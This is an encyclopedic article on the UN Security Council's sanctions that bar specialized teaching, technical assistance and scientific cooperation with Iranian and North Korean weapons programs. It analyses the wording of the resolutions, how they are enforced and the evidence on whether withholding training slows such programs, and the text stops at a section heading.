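# UN sanctions bans on specialized training and scientific cooperation with weapons programs

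## What these bans are and which resolutions contain them

Beginning in 2006, the United Nations Security Council restricted what other countries may teach Iran and North Korea, as well as what they may sell them. It aimed to slow the two countries' nuclear and missile programs by keeping out know-how, which customs inspections would not find. One set of provisions, the teaching ban, covers specialized courses and training for Iranian or North Korean nationals in disciplines that could serve those programs. Another, the technical-assistance ban, covers training, advice and services related to items that the sanctions already prohibit. A third, the cooperation suspension, applies only to North Korea and requires states to halt all scientific and technical cooperation with officially sponsored North Koreans, with some exceptions.

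An Iranian case from before the bans shows the problem. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Russian scientist, worked in Iran from about 1996 until about 2002. His stated job was to help set up a facility for making tiny diamonds with explosives. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), a Washington research group, quoted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as saying that he "also lectured on explosion physics and its applications" there. The IAEA suspected that Iran had gained more from his work than help with making diamonds. It reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with a high-explosives initiation system, a device that sets off an explosive charge at many points at once and can squeeze the core of a nuclear bomb evenly. Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011) named Danilenko as that expert.

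Danilenko denied any such role. "I understand absolutely nothing in nuclear physics," he told Radio Free Europe, as Global Issues reported in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011). In a December 2015 assessment, excerpted by The Iran Primer as *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the IAEA said it had information that Iran installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000, and that the cylinder matched an explosives firing chamber in the foreign expert's publications. The match is suggestive but does not show what he taught in person, though by his own account he did lecture. Whatever he passed on, he broke no UN sanction, because the Council imposed none on Iran until December 2006.

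### Intangible transfer and tacit knowledge

Specialized training and scientific cooperation are forms of what specialists call intangible transfer, which means passing on know-how, data, software or help without shipping a physical object. 38 North's *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* (2023) lists email, conversation, training and visual inspection among the channels. A foreign expert who shows a visitor how to run a controlled machine has made a transfer, and so has a colleague who shares experimental data through a cloud service.

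Buyers for weapons programs seek knowledge as well as parts. The IAEA (2011) listed what people associated with Iran's suspected weapons project had bought or tried to buy, including high-speed cameras, neutron sources, and training courses on neutron cross-section calculations and shock waves. Everything on the list also had civilian uses.

Only some of this knowledge can be written down. The rest is usually called tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from experienced people and that documents do not fully convey. A newcomer following a written procedure may have the right temperature and tolerances and still ruin one part after another until someone who has done the work helps them in person. Rihab Taha, who later headed Iraq's biological weapons program, earned a doctorate in England with a focus on plant pathogens, and the knowledge she brought home was mostly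 in her head.

According to 38 North, these bans matter more as a weapons program matures. Early on, the program needs to buy things, so sanctions on goods can hurt it. Later, its managers want the knowledge to make and maintain those things at home, and once they have it, export controls on goods become much less effective. Knowledge also lasts, and a state cannot take it back from someone who has completed a course the way it can seize a shipment of valves.

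### How a resolution binds anyone

The Council's power to order sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. Article 41 of that chapter covers measures short of armed force. The Council invoked both in every Iran and North Korea resolution that restricts the sharing of knowledge. When the Council adopted the first Iran sanctions, the Russian representative stressed that measures under Article 41 do not permit the use of force, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The American representative stressed that the text compelled all member states to deny Iran sensitive equipment, technology and technical assistance.

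Iran's representative objected that the Council was forcing his country to give up its right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states renounce nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger politically than legally, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' Charter obligations above their obligations under other treaties, and the Council aimed its measures at a defined set of "proliferation sensitive" activities (uranium enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel and heavy-water projects) and at missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon.

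Whether a sentence in a Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its verb. UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, as the IAEA (2011) noted, so "decides" usually marks a binding obligation and "calls upon" a request. Paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)*, the first to sanction Iran, contains both. In it, the Council calls upon states to be vigilant about letting in people who work on Iran's sensitive programs, and then decides that states shall notify it when certain named people enter.

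The UN Security Council changed the verb in the North Korean teaching ban. In *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, it called upon states to prevent specialized teaching. Seven years later, in resolution 2270, it decided that they shall prevent it. The full text of resolution 2270 is in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). The Council never made the same change to the Iranian ban.

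A request can still come with a binding duty to report. Paragraph 17 of resolution 1737, the clause on teaching Iranian nationals, is only a request. But in paragraph 19 the Council decided that all states shall report within 60 days on what they had done about a list of paragraphs that includes 17. Even a government that did nothing about Iranian students had to report that to the Council.

The Council gave the daily work to a sanctions committee for each country, made up of all fifteen Council members. Under resolution 1737, the Iran committee collects information from governments, acts on alleged violations, adds names and items to the lists, and rules on exemption requests. Under *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, the North Korea committee also decides, case by case, whether nuclear or aerospace collaborations with officially sponsored North Koreans may go ahead.

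The Council added panels of experts because diplomats are not investigators. The North Korea panel, created by resolution 1874, had up to seven members. They worked under the committee's direction, gathered and analyzed information on breaches, and recommended improvements, but could not punish anyone. Neither country has a working panel now, after vetoes in the Council.

The Council addresses its bans to states ("all Member States shall prevent"). In most legal systems, the bans apply to universities and companies only once their own government has turned them into a visa rule, an export regulation or a criminal offence. Until then, a professor who admits a North Korean doctoral student breaks no law. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council shows an early stage of this process. It restates, paragraph by paragraph, what resolution 1929 requires, including the duty to keep missile-related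 technology and technical assistance from reaching Iran.

Governments have written these bans into national law very unevenly. 38 North found that the United States, the European Union and South Korea had adequate legal frameworks for controlling intangible technology transfers, while many other countries had no such controls. The same UN provision can therefore lead to a license requirement in one country and no controls in another.

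### The provisions

These are the paragraphs that restrict knowledge, in order of adoption.

| Resolution and paragraph | Verb | Target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006), para. 8(c) | Decides | North Korea | Technical training, advice, services or assistance related to prohibited items, in either direction |
| 1737 (2006), para. 6 | Decides | Iran | Technical assistance or training, and financial and other services, related to prohibited items |
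| 1737 (2006), para. 16 | Decides | Iran | The IAEA's own technical cooperation, limited to humanitarian and safety purposes and some light-water reactor projects |
| 1737 (2006), para. 17 | Calls upon | Iran | Specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals in sensitive disciplines |
| 1874 (2009), para. 28 | Calls upon | North Korea | Specialized teaching or training of North Korean nationals in sensitive disciplines |
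| 1929 (2010), para. 9 | Decides | Iran | Technology or technical assistance related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons |
| 2270 (2016), para. 17 | Decides | North Korea | The same teaching and training as in 1874, now as an obligation and with named disciplines |
| 2321 (2016), para. 10 | Clarifies | North Korea | Five more disciplines that count under paragraph 17 of resolution 2270 |
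| 2321 (2016), para. 11 | Decides | North Korea | Scientific and technical cooperation involving officially sponsored persons or groups, except medical exchanges and activities that pass a review |

The five disciplines added in paragraph 10 of resolution 2321 are as binding as the earlier ones, even though the Council used the word "clarifies", because it was specifying the scope of a duty it had already imposed.

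The suspension of scientific cooperation in the last row comes from resolution 2321, though writers often credit it to resolution 2270. The Council adopted 2270 in March 2016, after North Korea's January nuclear test, and made the teaching ban binding. It adopted 2321 that November, after another test in September. The confusion likely comes from paragraph 5 of resolution 2270, which restated the 2006 ban on technical assistance and underscored that it rules out "any form of technical cooperation" with North Korea on launches that use ballistic missile technology, even when someone calls the rocket a satellite launcher. That paragraph concerns help with rockets, so a joint paper on crop genetics would have been lawful under 2270. Since 2321, if the North Korean partner has official sponsorship, such a paper needs a government's prior finding that it is harmless and advance notice to the committee.

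### Earlier models

The UN Security Council had tried to cut off weapons knowledge before. In November 1977, alarmed that South Africa was "at the threshold of producing nuclear weapons", it imposed an arms embargo under Chapter VII in *Resolution 418 (1977)*. Paragraph 4 also required all states to refrain from "any co-operation" with South Africa in making and developing nuclear weapons. This one-line clause lists no items or disciplines and has no exemptions, and the Council did not create a committee to follow up the embargo until a month later. A state could easily say that its help was for civilian reactors, and the clause did not explain how to check.

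The Iraq embargo was far more detailed. After the Gulf War, paragraph 24 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required states to keep preventing the supply to Iraq of arms and items for weapons of mass destruction. The embargo also covered technology under licensing or other transfer arrangements, and "personnel or materials for training or technical support services" related to the design, manufacture, use or maintenance of those items. The Council asked the Secretary-General for guidelines and, in paragraph 27, called upon states to maintain the national controls needed to make the embargo work.

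The technical-assistance bans on Iran and North Korea follow the 1991 Iraqi pattern of listing forbidden items and then forbidding help related to them. The cooperation suspension is closer to the 1977 South African clause because it targets cooperation itself, though the Council added the exemptions and review that the 1977 text lacked. The teaching ban has no real precedent in either. The earlier measures forbade help with weapons, but in 2006 the Council asked states to keep certain people from studying certain subjects, even when no weapon or listed item was involved.

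### What is in force

The Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between October 2006 and December 2017. According to a report on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they remain in place and bind all UN members. They have no end date, so lifting them would take a new Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. The earlier Iran resolutions, including the teaching clause and the technical-assistance bans, lapsed in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. Under resolution 2231's "snapback" provision, if a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member that was party to the deal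 could therefore bring the sanctions back alone, by complaining and then vetoing that vote.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback procedure, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia calls the snapback illegal. In September 2026 its delegation told the Council that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on the agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China sided with Russia. France replied that the snapback had lawfully restored the old measures and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this.

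If the snapback was valid, the old resolutions were back in force independently three weeks before Resolution 2231 expired, so its expiry did not end them. Russia's position therefore depends on its other claim, that the snapback was unlawful from the start. Most of the Council evidently disagrees, since eleven of its fifteen members voted that September to extend the Iran panel's mandate, which makes little sense unless there are sanctions to monitor. But those votes cannot make Russia or China apply the measures. Governments that accept the snapback are again required to withhold technical assistance related to prohibited items from Iran and asked to keep Iranian nationals out of sensitive courses, while those that share Russia's view recognize neither the requirement nor the request.

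## The ban on specialized teaching and training

The request about Iranian students is a single sentence in paragraph 17 of resolution 1737. The UN Security Council called upon governments to be vigilant and to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that "would contribute" to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities and its development of nuclear weapon delivery systems. The request covers teaching "within their territories or by their nationals". The North Korean ban reuses the sentence with a few changes, which account for most of the legal difference between the two bans.

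Early in the Iran negotiations, in October 2006, the United States and three European allies gave Russia and China a draft that would have barred Iranians from studying nuclear physics at foreign universities, according to *Draft Iran Resolution Would Restrict Students*, a summary of a New York Times report. The next day, the Daily Bruin, a student newspaper in Los Angeles, called the provision damaging in *Ban impedes enrichment of students, not uranium* (2006). Russia wanted a much narrower package. On 5 December the six powers negotiating over Iran agreed to confine the sanctions to "proliferation sensitive" activities, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No.4* (2006), and the teaching clause came to include that phrase. The revised draft would "urge" countries to keep Iranian students out of nuclear-related disciplines, according to China Daily's *Europeans circulate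 revised Iran draft* (2006).

The clause got little attention when the Council voted on 23 December. In the record of the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006), the American representative lists the resolution's measures, including a request about the travel of named individuals, but omits the one on teaching. The French representative spoke of denying Iran "external contributions, under any form whatsoever", which leaves unclear whether university study, such as a master's degree, is covered. The Russian representative thought that some of the wording could have been clearer, as is true of paragraph 17, but did not specify which parts.

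### The clause, part by part

Each state must enforce the ban on teaching within its territory and on teaching by its nationals abroad. Germany's duty therefore covers both a German physicist who teaches Iranians in Tehran and an Iranian physicist who teaches Iranians in Hamburg.

In English, "within their territories" could describe where the teaching happens or where the students live. In resolution 1737, a pair of commas suggests that it describes the teaching. The official Spanish text is clearer, because in it the UN Security Council asks states to prevent their nationals from giving such teaching and to prevent anyone from giving it on their territory. Resolution 2270 omits the commas, so the English phrase can also describe North Koreans who are in the country. The two readings lead to the same result for ordinary classroom teaching, but not for online teaching.

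The training ban depends only on the student's nationality, not on where the student lives, who pays the fees or what the student thinks of the government at home. It therefore covers an Iranian dissident but not a foreign engineer employed by Iran's enrichment program, though other sanctions may apply to that engineer. The suspension of scientific cooperation, by contrast, depends on official sponsorship.

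The Security Council never defined "specialized" or specified a degree level. "Training" is broader than "teaching" and can include a laboratory placement or instruction on a factory floor, even if the trainee isn't enrolled anywhere.

The teaching clause for Iran covers disciplines that would contribute to its "proliferation sensitive" activities, which are limited to enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work and do not include bomb design. If Vyacheslav Danilenko had given his lectures on explosion physics in 2007 instead of the 1990s, they would arguably have fallen outside this clause. The technical-assistance ban was more likely to cover them, because paragraph 4 lets a state block items related to any other topic that concerns the IAEA, and paragraph 6 then blocks help with those items. Neither country's teaching ban mentions chemical or biological weapons, so a doctorate on plant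 pathogens, like Rihab Taha's, would be outside both.

If a ban covers disciplines that "would contribute" to a weapons program, a government must predict that contribution, and a university or court can dispute the prediction. The wording for North Korea since 2009 is "could contribute", which requires only that a contribution be possible. Both wordings apply to the discipline, so a government does not have to show that a particular student intends harm.

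When the Netherlands restricted Iranian students, one Dutch critic argued in Expatica's *Iranian students take Dutch state to court* that the cabinet assumed both that students intended to pass information to Iran and that the fairly basic content of a master's course could help the nuclear program. Paragraph 17 applies regardless of a student's intentions, but it does depend on whether the course would be useful to the program, and the Council gave no guidance on that. Dick Leurdijk of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, sided with the government and read the paragraph as clearly expecting states to prevent specialized training. "Expecting" seems about right, because the paragraph is a request.

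### From request to obligation

The UN Security Council extended the clause to North Korea in June 2009, in paragraph 28 of resolution 1874. It changed "would" to "could" and kept "calls upon".

In paragraph 17 of Resolution 2270, published in March 2016, the Security Council changed the verb, dropped the words about vigilance, and replaced an "and" with an "or". The vigilance wording had let a state claim that it was at least monitoring the situation. Under the 2006 wording, a lawyer could also argue, on a very literal reading, that a discipline had to serve both nuclear activities and delivery systems, whereas for North Korea either is now enough.

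The Council also named disciplines for the first time:

- nuclear engineering
- aerospace engineering and aeronautical engineering
- geospatial navigation
- advanced physics
- "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences"
- "related disciplines"

In November 2016, in paragraph 10 of resolution 2321, the UN Security Council added advanced materials science and advanced chemical, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering to the subjects covered by the ban. It wrote that the banned teaching "includes, but is not limited to" these subjects.

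The lists therefore work as examples. The Council has already determined that teaching the listed subjects could contribute to the weapons programs, so governments do not need to reassess them. Governments must judge for themselves whether teaching any other subject could contribute, including mathematics, which is on neither list.

The word "advanced" comes before physics and computer simulation but not before nuclear, aerospace or aeronautical engineering, so a second-year aeronautics course may fall under the ban as long as it is "specialized". All five fields added later are also described as "advanced". The loosest phrase, "related computer sciences", leaves open whether the ban covers machine learning.

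### Who checks

The Council provided for almost no follow-up on the Iranian clause, paragraph 17 of resolution 1737. Paragraph 19 requires states to report on the clause, but paragraph 18, which sets out the sanctions committee's tasks, omits it from the measures on which the committee seeks information from governments, those whose alleged violations it examines, and those it is supposed to find ways to strengthen. If a country reported that it was doing nothing about Iranian students, the committee would have no assigned task to perform in response.

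This makes some sense, since a state cannot really violate a request, but it left no one to oversee the clause. Some English copies of the resolution suggest otherwise. In the copy on the Iran Watch website, the committee is to ask the IAEA how it is carrying out "paragraph 17". This is an error for paragraph 16, which covers the IAEA's own technical cooperation. The Spanish text has the right number.

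The exemptions in paragraph 9 for food, medical and other humanitarian purposes apply to goods and technical assistance, but not to the teaching covered by paragraph 17. The Council also left paragraph 17 out of paragraph 24, which lists the measures it promised to end once Iran had fully complied.

The North Korea ban is better supported. Paragraph 46 of resolution 2270 puts all of that resolution's measures under the committee's mandate, and paragraph 43 directs the committee to respond to violations, including by sanctioning more people and organizations. But the reporting duty became weaker. In 2006 the Council required states to report on a measure that it had only requested. The 2016 ban is mandatory, but the Council only "calls upon" states to report within 90 days on how they are implementing resolution 2270. The Council evidently knew that states were failing to report, because it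 also told the committee to give priority to those that had never done so.

### Four applicants

Suppose an Iranian student applies for a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at a university in a country that accepts the 2025 snapback. She is an Iranian national and would be taught on that country's territory, so she meets those two conditions of the clause, but the others probably aren't met. A general bachelor's degree is hard to call specialized, and it takes a long chain of reasoning to show that second-year thermodynamics "would contribute" to enrichment. Resolution 2321 mentions advanced mechanical engineering, but its list applies only to North Korea. Even if the clause did cover her degree, it is a request, so the country could admit her without breaching any obligation. A placement at a uranium enrichment company during her degree, however, would be specialized training in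 one of the sensitive activities themselves, and a government that allowed it would be rejecting the Council's request outright.

A host country must prevent the teaching of advanced materials science to a North Korean doctoral student, even if the thesis is about dental ceramics. The subject is on the 2016 list, a doctorate is ordinarily considered advanced, and the Council used the verb "decides", which makes the ban binding. The Council wrote that the prohibited teaching "includes" advanced materials science and did not exempt harmless topics, which counts against the argument that the ban covers only work with a conceivable weapons use. Nor did it provide a transition period for students who were already halfway through in November 2016. The only exception is a general power in resolution 2397 of December 2017, which lets the committee exempt any activity case by case for a purpose consistent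 with the resolutions' objectives. If the North Korean government sponsors the student, the suspension of scientific cooperation also applies, but an exemption from that suspension does not lift the teaching ban.

Paragraph 17 covers "Iranian nationals" and makes no exception for dual nationals. Read literally, it applies to a man with Iranian and Dutch passports who wants to study reactor physics in Delft. The Council did address states' own citizens in paragraph 11, which specifies that the travel provision in paragraph 10 never requires a state to refuse entry to its own nationals. The teaching clause has no such safeguard.

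The wording of the request does not settle whether the Netherlands should act on it. A request leaves room for domestic equality law, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in favor of dual nationals. *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) analyzes that case. The North Korean ban is binding and leaves less room. Taken literally, it would apply to a North Korean defector who has become a South Korean citizen and studies aeronautics in Seoul, if she is still a North Korean national. The Council wrote no exception for such cases, though it can hardly have wanted the ban to cover them.

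A North Korean living in one country might take a live online course in aerospace engineering from a lecturer who is in a second country and is a citizen of a third. The lecturer's country of citizenship has a clear duty, because "by their nationals" has no geographical limit. The country where the lecturer is located has a duty if "within their territories" describes the teaching, as in the Spanish text of the Iranian clause, but not if it describes the students.

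The obligations of the student's host country are the hardest to determine. The student watches the lecture on its territory, but the lecturer teaches from elsewhere. It is unclear whether the host would have to block the website or expel the student, or could leave the matter to the other two governments. The same questions arise if the student is Iranian, but the provision on Iranians is only a request.

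The ban is even harder to apply to recorded lectures, because nobody is teaching when the student watches, and the provider of a free public course may not know anyone's nationality. Unlike export-control lists, the teaching ban has no public-domain exemption for freely available information. The sensible reading is probably that teaching "of DPRK nationals" means teaching directed at them as enrolled students or trainees, which would leave a lecture posted for the whole world outside the ban, but a stricter government could reject that interpretation.

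### Does withholding training slow a program?

The ban assumes that a weapons program cut off from foreign teaching will move more slowly. The best case for this comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued in the American Journal of Sociology in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills that people pass to one another in person. They wrote that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented.

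A shorter version for The Independent also discusses Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join it because the job would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The historical record partly supports this. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful nuclear programs almost never hired foreigners for significant work. They used their own nationals, and in many cases a large part of the first generation had trained abroad. She found this pattern in nearly every successful program, from Britain, France and China in the 1950s onward.

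South Africa is her clearest case. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but did not know how to build or run a nuclear program. It sent them to American and European laboratories, mostly for peaceful work. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board.

This evidence is limited because Carrigan started from states that succeeded or made significant progress. Many other countries sent physicists abroad in the same decades and never built a bomb, so the pattern cannot show how much the training contributed. Estimates of how much time experienced people save a program vary widely. Some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the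 technology*. Carrigan gives an Iranian example in which the saving would have been much smaller. Iran's engineers kept losing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to a simple assembly mistake that an experienced colleague could have pointed out. They found the cause themselves, probably after a delay of weeks. A program may hit hundreds of such obstacles, but the example shows that people can rediscover tacit knowledge.

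R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made the strongest case against the ban's premise. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign assistance or controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programs and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Iran and Pakistan. He concluded that technology was once a real barrier but that this barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing surpassed what a centrifuge requires.

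Counts of programs that succeeded on their own differ slightly, perhaps because they measure different things. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 13 of 20 that had succeeded without outside help.

Kemp's finding is strong evidence against the claim that a teaching ban can stop a determined state, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a ban delays one. An engineer who built a centrifuge at home "without foreign assistance" may well have studied engineering abroad. Several of the independent programs were in countries like Italy and Sweden, which had excellent technical universities, so their success is little evidence of what a state without such universities could do. In addition, Kemp studied enrichment, while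 the teaching ban also covers missiles.

Weapons projects still often fail, so if access to technology no longer decides the outcome, something else must. In *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, Hymans (2013) found that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten launched since then have succeeded. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better than the early ones, since they had decades more knowledge.

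Kemp suggests that the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development program. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short for this reason, though he allows that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, likewise lists institutions capable of managing a huge construction project among the prerequisites, along with uranium and physicists.

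This brings the two sides closer together than they first appear. The South Africans went abroad to learn how to run a program, a tacit skill that people are much more likely to pick up by working in a functioning laboratory than by attending lectures. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the spread of centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, who took it there, had learned it on the job at a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in the European enrichment company Urenco. The record therefore supports restricting placements and jobs in sensitive facilities more than it supports restricting degrees. The Council's wording covers "training" as well as "teaching", but it lists academic disciplines, which steers governments toward university admissions.

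The bans also came late. In Carrigan's account, states depend most on foreign training while a program is young, and less as they build up their own schools and laboratories. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, three years before the Council asked states to stop such training. North Korea had tested four nuclear devices by the time the teaching ban against it became binding.

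## The ban on technical assistance, services and technology

The technical-assistance ban depends on the equipment involved, while the teaching ban depends on the student's nationality and subject. Governments must identify items that Iran or North Korea is barred from having, such as centrifuge parts or rocket motors, and stop people from helping either country get, make or run them. The ban clearly covers an engineer who repairs a centrifuge in Iran, but it covers a professor who lectures there on fluid dynamics only if the lectures concern a prohibited item.

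### The clauses

The oldest version of this ban is paragraph 8(c) of resolution 1718, from October 2006. Under it, states must stop anyone from giving North Korea "technical training, advice, services or assistance" connected with supplying, making, maintaining or using the arms and weapons-program items that the same paragraph prohibits. The clause also covers transfers from North Korea, so a government breaches it if its army hires North Korean technicians to service missiles.

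The ban expands whenever items are added to the lists it covers. In resolution 2321, the UN Security Council extended it to the items in a new annex and to a list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) relevant to conventional arms. The sanctions committee had 15 days to adopt that list and must update it every 12 months. A government whose regulations still use the 2006 lists would not be enforcing the full ban.

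The UN Security Council set out the ban for Iran in three paragraphs of resolution 1737. Paragraph 3 prohibits most items on the main nuclear and missile lists. Paragraph 4 prohibits other items if a state judges that they would contribute to certain activities. Paragraph 6 prohibits technical assistance, training, financing, brokering and other services related to the supply, sale, transfer, manufacture or use of these items.

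Paragraph 6 covers only help provided "to Iran", so it may not cover explaining a centrifuge to an Iranian student in Hamburg. The teaching clause partly fills this gap. Paragraph 3 exempts equipment for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, so training people to use that equipment remained lawful. Russia could therefore keep training Iranians to run the reactor it was building at Bushehr.

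Paragraph 9 of resolution 1929 (2010) requires states to prevent transfers of technology or technical assistance related to Iranian activity, including launches, involving ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. The paragraph has no list of controlled items, so a regulator does not have to identify a listed part but must show, based on range and payload, that the missile could carry a nuclear weapon.

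### What a regulator has to show

Suppose a Swiss technician visits Tehran to recalibrate a frequency changer, a power supply that sets how fast a centrifuge spins. The Swiss authorities would need to prove that the changer is a prohibited item, that the technician gave assistance, and that the assistance related to the item's manufacture or use. All three are easy to prove here because frequency changers made for centrifuges are on the nuclear list, and recalibrating one helps its owner use it.

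The ban covers training and other technical help only if they relate to a prohibited item. A technician who teaches a week's course on power electronics is providing training, but the course is not tied to a prohibited item. If he recalibrates an ordinary industrial frequency changer in a cement works, his help relates to a particular machine, but not to a prohibited one. The Swiss government could prohibit that machine by deciding that it would contribute to enrichment, but it would first have to know about the machine.

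The link is usually the hardest part to prove. Customs officers can seize and measure a frequency changer, but a conversation leaves no such evidence unless someone recorded it or is willing to describe it.

### What counts as technology

The Council took its definition of technology from lists that exporting governments had negotiated for their own licensing. The two nuclear lists, a "trigger list" of items made for nuclear work and a list of dual-use items, come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines the IAEA publishes. The missile list comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), another group of exporting governments.

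The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006) contains the trigger list that resolution 1737 cites. In 2010 the Council replaced that list with the version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), which has the same definitions. The missile list's definitions are nearly identical.

| Term | Meaning in the lists | Example |
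|---|---|---|
| Technology | Specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item, as technical data or technical assistance | How to balance a centrifuge rotor |
| Technical data | Blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, designs, specifications and manuals, written down or recorded | A drawing of the rotor |
| Technical assistance | Instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services | A week of coaching at the balancing machine |
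| Software | One or more computer programs fixed in a tangible medium | A program that simulates a warhead's re-entry |
| In the public domain | Available with no restriction on passing it on; copyright does not count as a restriction | A journal article on rotor dynamics |
| Basic scientific research | Work done mainly to learn fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim | Measuring how shock waves travel through a metal |

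"Use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, and "development" runs from the first design concept to the testing of prototypes. Information counts as technology only if it is specific and required for a listed item, so general engineering knowledge that merely helps does not count.

The trigger list's definitions do not include the word "software". The dual-use list covers software, as its title in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006) indicates, and so does the missile list. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines software separately from technology. The distinction matters because a program runs, while technology is information that a person applies, and AI model weights do not fit neatly into either category.

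The lists exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. On the missile list, as reprinted by the South African government, "in the public domain" also covers software. A blueprint for a listed part stops being controlled technology once its owner publishes it without restrictions. The research exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so the same shock-wave experiment may be exempt in a physics department but controlled in a warhead laboratory.

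Neither exemption covers an expert who goes beyond the published material. A visitor who reads out his own journal article transfers nothing controlled, but if he then explains why his host's apparatus keeps failing after looking at it, he is passing on working knowledge, which is technical assistance by definition.

It is not entirely certain that the exemptions are part of the UN ban. For the trigger list, paragraph 3 cites only the numbered sections that describe materials and equipment, and the definitions and exemptions come before those sections. For the missile list, it cites the entire document except for one item. The sensible reading is that the ban includes the definitions from both lists, because "technology" in paragraph 3 would otherwise have no clear meaning.

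Paragraph 6 is harder to read this way, because it prohibits "any technical assistance or training" and has no exemption for published information. It also does not mention development, so it does not clearly cover help with a design that nobody has started to manufacture. Paragraph 3 covers such help, as technology, but with the exemptions, so a careful regulator would check both paragraphs.

The Council also set a stricter rule than the supplier governments had set for themselves. The trigger list's guidelines ask those governments to control technology as closely as the items themselves, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". Paragraphs 3 and 6 omit that qualification, so a country with no law on intangible transfers could follow the guidelines and still fail to comply with the resolution.

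### The catch-all

No list can name everything useful to a weapons program, so export-control systems usually add a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted items when a state judges that they would contribute to a prohibited program. Paragraph 4(b) of resolution 1737 is such a clause. It covers items on neither the nuclear nor the missile lists "if the State determines" that they would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or nuclear weapon delivery systems.

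Paragraph 4(c) extends the same power to activities related to other topics about which the IAEA has expressed concern. This provision covers bomb design, which the resolution's other categories leave out. In the preamble, the Council refers to an IAEA report of February 2006 and to topics that could have "a military nuclear dimension". In that report, the IAEA raised questions about high-explosives tests and the design of a missile re-entry vehicle, the part that protects a warhead on its way down.

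The exporting state makes this judgment itself. The Council set no standard of evidence and did not tell states how hard to look, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about identical lathes and both comply. The sanctions committee can add an item to the outright prohibition in paragraph 3, but the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007) require it to decide by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members can block the addition.

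Paragraph 6 bans help with the items specified in paragraphs 3 and 4. An unlisted item falls under paragraph 4 only if a state makes a finding about it. Without that finding, help with the item is not prohibited, so a government can avoid the obligation by choosing not to look into the item.

The Council later reduced this discretion. Resolution 1803 (2008) prohibited the supply of nearly everything on the nuclear dual-use list, with exceptions for light-water reactors. Paragraph 13 of resolution 1929 (2010) lowered the test for unlisted items from "would contribute" to "could contribute". The exporting state still decides whether an unlisted item meets that test.

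### The humanitarian exemption

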